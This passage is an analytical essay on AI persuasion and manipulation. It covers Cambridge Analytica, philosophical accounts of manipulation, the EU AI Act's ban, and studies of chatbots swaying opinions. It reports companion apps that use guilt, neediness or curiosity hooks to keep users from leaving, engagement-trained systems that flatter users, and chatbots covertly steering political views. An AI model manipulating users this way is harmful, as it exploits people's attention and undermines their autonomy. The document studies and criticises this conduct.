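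At the end of his lecture, Bradford Hill similarly said he would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because little would be lost if the suspicion were wrong. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up smoking or the fats and sugar they enjoy.

The risk of irreversible harm is a further reason to act early. If a harm can be undone, a government can wait to learn more and correct its mistake later, though people may suffer in the meantime. If the harm is permanent, a government that waits may miss its only chance to prevent it.

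One could object that a large enough imaginary disaster would then justify banning anything. Price replies that we should rely on the judgment of experts, and that many of them consider a disaster caused by AI far from improbable. This is reasonable, although their probability estimates are themselves judgments and can't be checked against past disasters of the same kind.

Hansson adds that precautions can be hard to reverse too. In the early 1980s many countries imposed a lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, to keep HIV out of blood supplies. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries kept it. A precaution against AI can also reduce people's autonomy, as the users who complained about paternalistic filters would point out. It therefore makes sense to start with measures that impose little burden and are easy to withdraw, such as requiring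 companies to record every change to a chatbot's instructions, rather than with a ban on adults asking for personal advice.

### Three grades

We can use the answers to the six questions to sort fears into three grades. A fear is demonstrated if researchers or investigators have established the loss in real people, at roughly the feared size and reach. It is plausible but unmeasured if evidence supports the main steps of the mechanism but nobody has reliably measured the result. It is speculative if at least one key step rests on conjecture.

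Each grade applies to a single claim, because a topic usually includes several. For example, it has been demonstrated that the Dutch authorities wrongly took options away from tens of thousands of parents, but it would be speculative to say that every government with such software will do the same.

Only a demonstrated fear is fully well-grounded, but a speculative one may still be true, and the right study can change a fear's grade. The grade also doesn't settle what to do, since a government may have good reason to prepare for a speculative disaster and to ignore a demonstrated but trivial nuisance.

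### Cambridge Analytica

The British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica became the standard example of manipulation by algorithm. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an audience in New York that the company had a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Campaigns could then fit each message to the recipient's personality, a practice called psychographic targeting. In March 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, said the company had harvested millions of Facebook profiles to target people's "inner demons". The data came from a personality quiz that about 270,000 people had installed, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

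The votes were allegedly inauthentic, because voters would have acted on fears that somebody had secretly stirred up. The campaign would have inferred people's personalities from their Facebook "Likes" and shown them matching advertisements, which would have changed their votes.

There was some evidence for the first step. In a 2013 study, personality scores predicted from Likes correlated with people's questionnaire scores at about 0.3 to 0.4. This is impressive for such simple data, but it means Likes accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in questionnaire scores, so many voters would have received a message meant for a different personality.

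The best evidence for the second step came from three field experiments that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. In the first, they advertised a beauty retailer to women on Facebook whose Likes suggested they were extraverted or introverted. One advertisement for extraverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and one for introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 54% more likely to buy something than women who saw a mismatched one.

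The absolute effect was tiny. The advertisements reached about 3.1 million women, of whom 390 made a purchase. If matched and mismatched advertisements reached similar numbers, about 15 in 100,000 women bought something after a matched one and about 10 in 100,000 after a mismatched one, so matching led to about five more purchases per 100,000 women. Newspapers usually reported the percentage increase rather than this absolute difference.

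Even this number is uncertain. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. Its software tends to show an advertisement to the members of an audience it predicts will respond. The women who saw the matched version may therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the match. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but without random assignment no one can be sure how much of the difference the matching caused.

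Nobody measured the third step. Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 by a combined 78,000 votes or so, out of 13.9 million. If matched advertisements had changed votes at the rate they sold cosmetics, about 700 people would have switched sides, moving the margin by 1,400. This is only an illustration, because voting differs from buying and a campaign can show the same person many advertisements. But the effect would have had to be more than fifty times as large to decide the election.

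The reach and duration of the influence are just as uncertain. The 87 million people whose data was taken didn't necessarily all see targeted advertisements. Nobody knows how long any effect lasted, though even a brief one could matter on election day because voters can't change their votes afterwards. As for endorsement, many people were furious to learn what had happened to their data, but nobody asked a sample of voters whether they would stand by their vote after learning why they had seen a particular message.

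In October 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported after a long investigation that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. It had probably exaggerated its claim to hold over 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, and some of the company's own staff had doubted that its predictions were accurate. The regulator also found that the company had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum. The investigation examined computers and documents rather than voters, so it couldn't show that the advertisements had no effect. But it undermined the main reason for believing they were extraordinarily powerful, which was the company's own sales talk. Lazar similarly criticizes writers who took advertisers' claims about targeting at face value when research had found modest effects at most.

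The scandal therefore involves claims of all three grades. The claim that a company obtained the data of tens of millions of people without proper consent is demonstrated, and this was wrong whether or not it changed a single vote. The claim that some voters were swayed because an advertisement suited their personality is plausible but unmeasured. The claim that psychographic targeting decided the 2016 election is speculative. Chatbots can answer a voter's objections, which Facebook advertisements could not, so evidence about one doesn't settle how persuasive the other is.

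### Earlier panics about technology

Sceptics often point out that people have feared new media before. In a 2020 article, the psychologist Amy Orben cites a 1941 study that described most of the children it examined as severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. People later had similar worries about television, video games and social media. Orben calls this pattern the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics".

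In her account, parents and journalists become alarmed about a new technology, and politicians respond by asking scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can offer reliable advice, a newer technology appears, the public loses interest in the old one, and the process begins again.

This history is a good reason to be wary of alarm about AI, especially when it rests on anecdotes. But it doesn't show that the earlier fears were all false. If Orben is right, many of them faded because people moved on, often before anybody had tested them properly. Some fears may also have been well grounded but not come true because people were warned in time. Lazar argues that discrimination by algorithms has done less damage than many experts feared partly because researchers exposed it early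 and developed ways to reduce it.

Past false alarms are also weak evidence about a technology that works differently from earlier ones. Children who listened to a radio drama in 1941 all heard the same programme, and the actors could not hear them. A chatbot adapts its replies to what each user tells it. This could make it more harmful than radio or more helpful. To find out which, researchers have to study people who use chatbots.

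## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A chatbot that adapts to each user can explain a pension scheme in words the user understands. It can also wait until the user is tired and lonely before recommending a purchase. Most people would call only the second manipulation, but it is hard to say exactly what distinguishes the two.

Suppose the recruitment agency from the earlier example wants the woman to leave her job. Its chatbot could use rational persuasion, giving her reasons she can weigh, such as the fact that other firms in town pay more. It could nudge her by making "Draft my resignation letter" the first of three buttons. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined it in 2008, steers people in a predictable direction without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. The chatbot could deceive her by claiming that her employer is about to close. It could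 coerce her by threatening to forward her complaints to her manager unless she resigns, which would leave her no acceptable alternative. Or it could manipulate her by bringing up her manager every night at eleven, because her past messages show that she is angriest then.

The simplest definition of manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. By that definition, the order of the buttons and the smell of bread outside a bakery are both manipulative. Philosophers have therefore looked for something more specific that manipulative influences share. Many of them count deception as one form of manipulation.

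### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. The target doesn't know that someone is steering her and couldn't easily find out. The chatbot that waits until eleven fits this definition, because it would probably lose its influence over her if she knew why it chose that hour. But some manipulation is open. A mother tells her grown-up son, "Go on your trip, I'll just spend Christmas alone." He knows what she is doing and complains about it to his friends, but he cancels the trip.

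On a second account, manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example is an image that flashes by too fast to notice. But this account leaves out manipulation that works through reasoning. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago arranges for Desdemona's handkerchief to turn up with another man and lets Othello infer that she is unfaithful. The account also covers too much, because it would count a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet as manipulation. The photograph works through disgust, but it may help a smoker take seriously a risk she knew only as a number.

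Robert Noggle's account, first published in 1996, handles both cases. Noggle holds that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation, and that a manipulator tries to induce a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards. Iago knows that Othello has no cause for jealousy, whereas the smoker has good reason to be afraid. Flattery also counts as manipulation, since the flatterer doesn't believe his compliments. The account has more trouble with someone who asks a colleague for the same favour every ten minutes until she gives in. She believes nothing false, and her irritation is appropriate. Noggle has since widened his account to include pressure that gets people to act against their better judgement.

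Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. This description fits the colleague and the mother but not Iago, because Othello feels no pressure from him. It also counts some honest dealing as manipulation. A landlord puts pressure on a tenant when he truthfully tells her that two other people want the flat and that he needs an answer by six, but he is also giving her information she needs.

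Perhaps "manipulation" covers two things, trickery and pressure. Keeping them apart is useful in studying AI because they require different evidence. To show that a chatbot tricked someone, a researcher has to compare what the person came to believe or feel with the facts. To show that it pressured someone, the researcher has to find out whether the person would rather have refused.

### Manipulation without intentions

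Iago and the mother both want something, but it is unclear whether a chatbot does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* distinguishes between describing a system as if it had goals, which can help predict what it will do, and claiming that it really has intentions. A user's impression that her chatbot wants her to stay is weak evidence that it has intentions, since people readily see them where there are none. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched triangles and a circle move around a screen described the movements as pursuit and escape.

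One answer is that the intention belongs to the designer. This works for the recruitment agency, but not for a chatbot that learned from users' ratings to flatter them, if nobody at the company wanted it to.

A second answer depends on what the system was rewarded for in training. Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a system manipulates people if it acts as though it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change them. If developers reward long conversations, training will favour whatever prolongs them, including making users feel guilty. Researchers can test for this without settling whether the system has a mind, for example by comparing versions trained with and without the reward. But an AI maths tutor rewarded for better exam results also acts as though it had an incentive to change its pupils, and they may not know how it picks their exercises, yet few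 people would call it manipulative.

Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see her reasons. A system that developers select only for how long it holds attention is careless in this sense, because the quality of the user's reasons plays no part in the selection. But careless influence can be good for the person it reaches. An advertiser may print an accurate list of a drill's features only because tests showed that lists sell drills. Klenk would have to call this manipulative, though the buyer gets the information she needs.

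Training and carelessness are more useful than the designer's intention for judging most chatbots, because researchers can investigate them even when nobody planned the result. Neither settles every case, so what the system does to its users still matters. Two experiments show how much a judgment of manipulation can depend on the details.

### A week on Facebook

Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, designed by Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, filtered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. The News Feed, a stream of friends' posts, already left out many posts because people's friends wrote more than anyone could read. In one half of the experiment, each post containing at least one positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being removed, depending on the user. The other half did the same with posts containing at least one negative word. In the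 control groups, software removed a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The people who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people, or 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues answered that small effects add up on a site as large as Facebook, where even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

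The experiment measured the words people wrote, and someone can write fewer cheerful words without feeling worse. People whose feeds lost positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words altogether, a finding that attracted less attention.

The study treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. The journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

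It is less clear that the experiment was manipulative. The influence was hidden, and any change in people's moods didn't come from argument. But the researchers weren't trying to steer anyone towards a particular decision. On Noggle's account, it would matter whether they meant to give users a gloomier or rosier picture of their friends' lives than the facts supported. Facebook also already selected what appeared in the ordinary feed to hold users' attention. The strongest complaint is that the company used people as test subjects without asking them, which was wrong whether or not it also manipulated them.

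### Goodbyes on companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that people said goodbye to the chatbot before leaving in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections of chats. To study how companion apps respond, they had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges the model sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply.

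They found emotional manipulation in 59% of the replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described physically holding the user back.

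The audit is good evidence that several popular apps responded this way in 2025, but it doesn't show why. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the companies earn more when people stay longer. The companies may have trained their systems to keep users talking. But on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and users had created many of the characters on at least one of these apps. A character may beg a user to stay because somebody wrote it to be possessive.

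To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion built for the experiment. Participants then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. After a friendly farewell, they sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. After "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" had a smaller effect, with 0.93 messages and 42 seconds.

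Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, but neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Needy or controlling replies made people angry, and some wrote back to protest. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many answered politely even when Jessie "grabbed" them by the arm. In these cases, more messages didn't mean that people had changed their minds.

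The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation somewhat, because the friendly farewell closed the conversation while the other replies invited an answer. An innocent question such as "Any plans for tonight?" might also have kept people for a minute, but nobody tested one. On the other hand, the participants had only just met Jessie. In another experiment, the hook worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen, but that is weak evidence about users who have talked to the same companion for a year.

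In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and judged it. The plea and the imaginary grab made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hook did neither, although people still rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. So the tactic that kept people longest was also one of the least likely to put them off, and a company that tracked only usage and complaints would have little reason to remove it.

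The table applies the accounts to the two experiments.

| Account | Facebook's filtered feed | "One more thing" | "Please don't leave" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Hidden, but not aimed at a decision | Yes, if the user doesn't see its purpose | No, the appeal is open |
| Bypassing reason | Yes, if moods changed | Doubtful, since curiosity can be a reason to stay | Partly, if she stays out of pity or politeness |
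| Trickery | Only if it was meant to misrepresent friends' lives | Yes, if there is nothing worth hearing | Yes, if it makes her believe the app needs her |
| Pressure | No | Very little | Yes |
| Carelessness | Arguably | Yes, if training rewarded only longer chats | Yes, if training rewarded only longer chats |

Noggle's account refers to the manipulator's own standards, which an app may not have. With some adjustment for this, it seems to fit the two companion replies best, because Jessie had nothing in particular to say and did not need anyone.

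### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act covers systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the objective or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divide this into four conditions, all of which a case must meet.

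First, somebody must put the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The ban therefore applies both to the company that develops a chatbot and to a business that offers it to customers. Systems that exist only for scientific research are exempt. So is research on a system before its release, except for tests under real-world conditions.

Second, the system must use one of the three kinds of technique. The Act doesn't define them. In the guidelines, manipulation usually involves covert influence that exploits psychological weaknesses, which is close to the view of Susser and colleagues. But the ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist, so it includes some forms of pressure. No human needs to have intended the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or because people rate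 it higher when it uses them. The ban doesn't apply if the behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court might read "purposefully" more strictly.

Third, the distortion must be substantial. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, but they can examine an individual case when the manipulation is personalised. They can act before the effect occurs if it is likely.

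Fourth, there must be significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity, its duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability all count. According to the guidelines, the ban is meant to protect individual autonomy and wellbeing, but a loss of autonomy is not among the main types of harm they list. In one of their examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the ban does not apply because the chatbot is unlikely to harm them significantly. A smoker who had never agreed to this could reasonably feel manipulated, even if her health improved.

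There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum treats this as a fifth condition and concludes that the threshold for the ban is high and partly subjective.

A violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight countries had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, though the deadline was the previous August. The first test of enforcement concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test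 over lab incidents* (2026). No case about manipulation under Article 5(1)(a) seems to have become public by early December 2026.

Lawmakers added to the Act's list of banned practices in 2026, but the additions concern sexual images. Since 2 December, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Unlike the ban on manipulation, the new provisions don't require proof of significant harm. A system that generates intimate images of adults without their consent is banned if it was meant to produce such images or if its maker failed to take reasonable precautions.

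### The two experiments under the Act

Facebook's experiment took place long before the Act, but a company could repeat it today. The research exemption would probably not apply, because the company would be testing a product on its actual users. A filter that only looks for words on a list probably would not count as AI. Even if it did, a change of one word in a thousand is hardly a substantial distortion of behaviour, and the study found no harm. A version that removed every cheerful post from the feeds of depressed teenagers for a year might substantially distort their behaviour and harm them.

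The companion apps come closer. A company that offers one in the EU meets the first condition, and a false promise of "one more thing" is plausibly a deceptive or manipulative technique. But it's doubtful that staying another minute is a substantial distortion, and a lost minute is not significant harm. Suppose a user says goodbye once a day and meets the most effective hook 37% of the time. If she stays an extra 82 seconds each time she meets it, as in the experiment, she loses about three hours a year.

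Her case would be stronger if the replies were part of a longer pattern. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm in such relationships comes from the effect of a whole sequence of exchanges, though each message may look harmless by itself. The guidelines also cover cumulative effects. Among their examples are two companion apps. One uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour, and this app could fall under the ban. The other is human-like and engaging but unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, and it remains legal. De Freitas and colleagues didn't follow users for long enough to show which description fits the apps they tested.

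Other laws may be easier to apply. EU consumer law prohibits unfair practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision she would not otherwise have made, and the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from manipulating users through the design of their interfaces. Neither requires significant harm, but a regulator would first have to show that the law covers a chatbot's goodbye.

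The recruitment agency's chatbot would be a clearer violation of Article 5(1)(a) than either experiment. The agency paid for hidden influence over a major decision, and users who resign because of it could lose their income. The agency would probably argue that the advice hardly affected anyone, so a regulator would need to measure how much such a chatbot can change people's minds.

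## How much AI systems change opinions and votes

To measure persuasion, researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, let some of them talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then ask everyone again. A control group chats about something neutral or doesn't chat at all. On a scale from 0 to 100, an effect of ten points means the average answer ended up ten points closer to the chatbot's position than in the control group. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so the effect doesn't show how many people changed sides.

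Most of these experiments are about politics, so for a regulator they are only indirect evidence of how far a chatbot could push the woman towards resigning. But they give a good idea of what makes a chatbot persuasive and how long its influence lasts.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

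The study is best known for finding that extra training made a model up to 51% more persuasive and that a better prompt added up to 27%. Both are relative gains. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, up from 8.3, so the 27% amounts to 2.3 points. The 51% appears to come from a small open-source model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9.

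This gain came from training a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. The table compares this method with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
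| Reward model, on open-source models | 2.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Reward model, on models that companies had already trained extensively | 0.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Personalisation, which made Cambridge Analytica sound so dangerous, had the smallest effect. Some of the models had information about what a participant thought and why, and some were also trained on data about people's age, gender and party. No method of using such information increased persuasion by more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But a chatbot can learn much more about someone from a year of conversations than the few facts used here, so these results don't settle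 how persuasive a long-term companion could be.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When prompted to give facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people.

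### Where the "25 points" come from

Hause Lin and colleagues studied chatbots that campaigned for real candidates, and *Nature* published the study in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the results. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to support either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that it would try to persuade them. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, which is more than a typical political advertisement achieves. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

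Similar chatbots had larger effects elsewhere. In Canada and Poland, around the 2025 national elections, they moved voters who favoured the other side by about ten points. The effect was also at least ten points among Massachusetts voters deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump and Harris long before, but few had thought much about psychedelics.

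The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a far higher figure in its account of AI and elections, writing that one model optimised for persuasion shifted "opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points". It cites both studies, but the number comes from the British one. David Rand, who worked on both, used almost the same words in a university press release reproduced in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

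The "opposition voters" were British participants who initially disagreed with a policy statement, not people who switched parties. The preprint estimates that they moved 26.5 points toward agreement after the chat, and that participants in general moved 15.9 points. Both figures are statistical estimates for a chatbot that combines the most effective model, prompt and training, and the study did not measure votes. Lin's two or three points are the better guide for a contest between two famous candidates.

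### Debaters and petitions

A campaign that couldn't use chatbots would use people, so human persuaders are a sensible baseline. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to argue with members of the public by text. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who opposed the position at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

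The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of material they could supply, which no human can match in a text chat.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

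A person's opinions can also change without her actions changing, and vice versa. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address after a short conversation with a chatbot. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Facts worked best for changing opinions but had no special advantage in getting signatures.

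The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. This matters for autonomy because a man who has worried about nuclear weapons for years and signs a petition after a chatbot encourages him is acting on a value he already held. One could say the chatbot helped him, though he might see it differently if it made him feel that refusing would let everyone down.

### Assistants that finish people's sentences

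Writing assistants can influence people who don't want to discuss politics. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's opinion, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. Most didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

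Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later tested the same idea with more than 2,500 people, who wrote about contested issues such as the death penalty. Their opinions again moved towards the views in the assistant's suggestions, and most were unaware of it. The suggestions had more influence than similar text that people only read. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

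*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with AI search their memory less for their own ideas and spend more effort judging and developing the assistant's suggestions. If the woman drafts an email to her sister about her job, and the assistant keeps completing her sentences with complaints, she may accept or reject each one carefully but never get round to writing about the colleagues she likes. Her sister could be misled too, because AI help also affects how readers see a writer's opinions, a problem that *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines.

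Christman's conditions suggest an experiment in which people learn how an influence worked and then say whether they stand by the result. The warning given after the writing task comes close to this, and the participants who received it mostly kept their new opinion. Perhaps they thought the arguments were good, or perhaps, like Benson's student with her beliefs about her looks, they had absorbed the influence too well to judge it from outside. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

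Warnings may work better against open argument, because it's easier to discount what a distrusted opponent says than a sentence one has just finished writing. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed a mistaken belief about economics with ChatGPT. Those who had first read that it was politically biased changed their minds less.

### Feeds on Facebook and X

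For a long time, the best evidence suggested that social media algorithms had little effect on political opinions. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right* reports that turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its usual algorithm around the election, so the experiment may have compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version.

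Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people turn an algorithm on. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. The party they identified with did not change.

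Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. While it was on, people started following conservative activists it recommended, and they kept following them afterwards, according to University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*. This may also be why the 2020 experiment found no effect, since its participants had used the algorithm for years before the researchers turned it off. Someone who leaves the algorithmic feed is still influenced by it through the accounts she followed while using it. It is as hard to say whether she really chose those accounts as it was for the girl whose feed had dropped carpentry.

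During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. The extension let them run the experiment without the platform's cooperation. People's feelings towards the opposing party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer such posts, and about two points colder when they saw more.

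These effects are modest, and X has changed its algorithm since 2023. But unlike participants in most chatbot experiments, these people were reading what they normally read on a service they already used.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In most chatbot experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, which few people do by choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. They instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the same chatbot without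 this instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect only just distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The one-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero.

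The hidden persuasion had little effect partly because there was so little of it. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversations with only a third of the users. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, but by the end 40% of users had still never seen the subject mentioned. If all of the effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A brief remark in a conversation about household budgets is evidently much less persuasive than a debate.

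The comparison is somewhat biased against hidden persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately but measured the effect of the hidden remarks days or weeks later, when it had had time to fade. They also tested only one policy. A company that wanted users to trust business more in general could try to persuade them in almost any conversation about work or money. Even so, this study is the most realistic test of the fear that an AI company could quietly change its users' opinions, and it gives little support to the idea that a single instruction would be enough.

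### Elections and the sceptics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes several cases of AI in recent elections. Between July 2023 and July 2024, researchers counted 82 deepfakes (fake recordings or images made with AI) of public figures in 38 countries. Robocalls used a clone of the American president's voice to urge people not to vote in a primary. Romania's highest court annulled a presidential election after complaints of digital interference, including claims that a platform had favoured one candidate. The platform disputed those claims.

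These cases show that people tried to deceive voters, and the robocalls attacked voters' agency as well as their beliefs. But a count of deepfakes doesn't measure how many people believed them, let alone how many voted differently. Similarly, for the US midterm elections of November 2026, one can count the advertisements made with AI and what campaigns paid to show them, but measuring their effect on the vote would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't see them.

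Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were plentiful and easy to produce before chatbots, and most people see few of them. Those who seek them out already have more than they can read, so a larger supply changes little. They don't need better fakes either, since a real photograph with a false caption often convinces them. Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would make much difference.

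Later experiments have supported them on personalisation, and their view that attention is the scarce resource fits the results of Velez and colleagues. Voters are also harder to sway than participants in an experiment, because they hear both sides for months rather than one side for ten minutes. If both campaigns use equally good chatbots, much of the chatbots' influence may cancel out.

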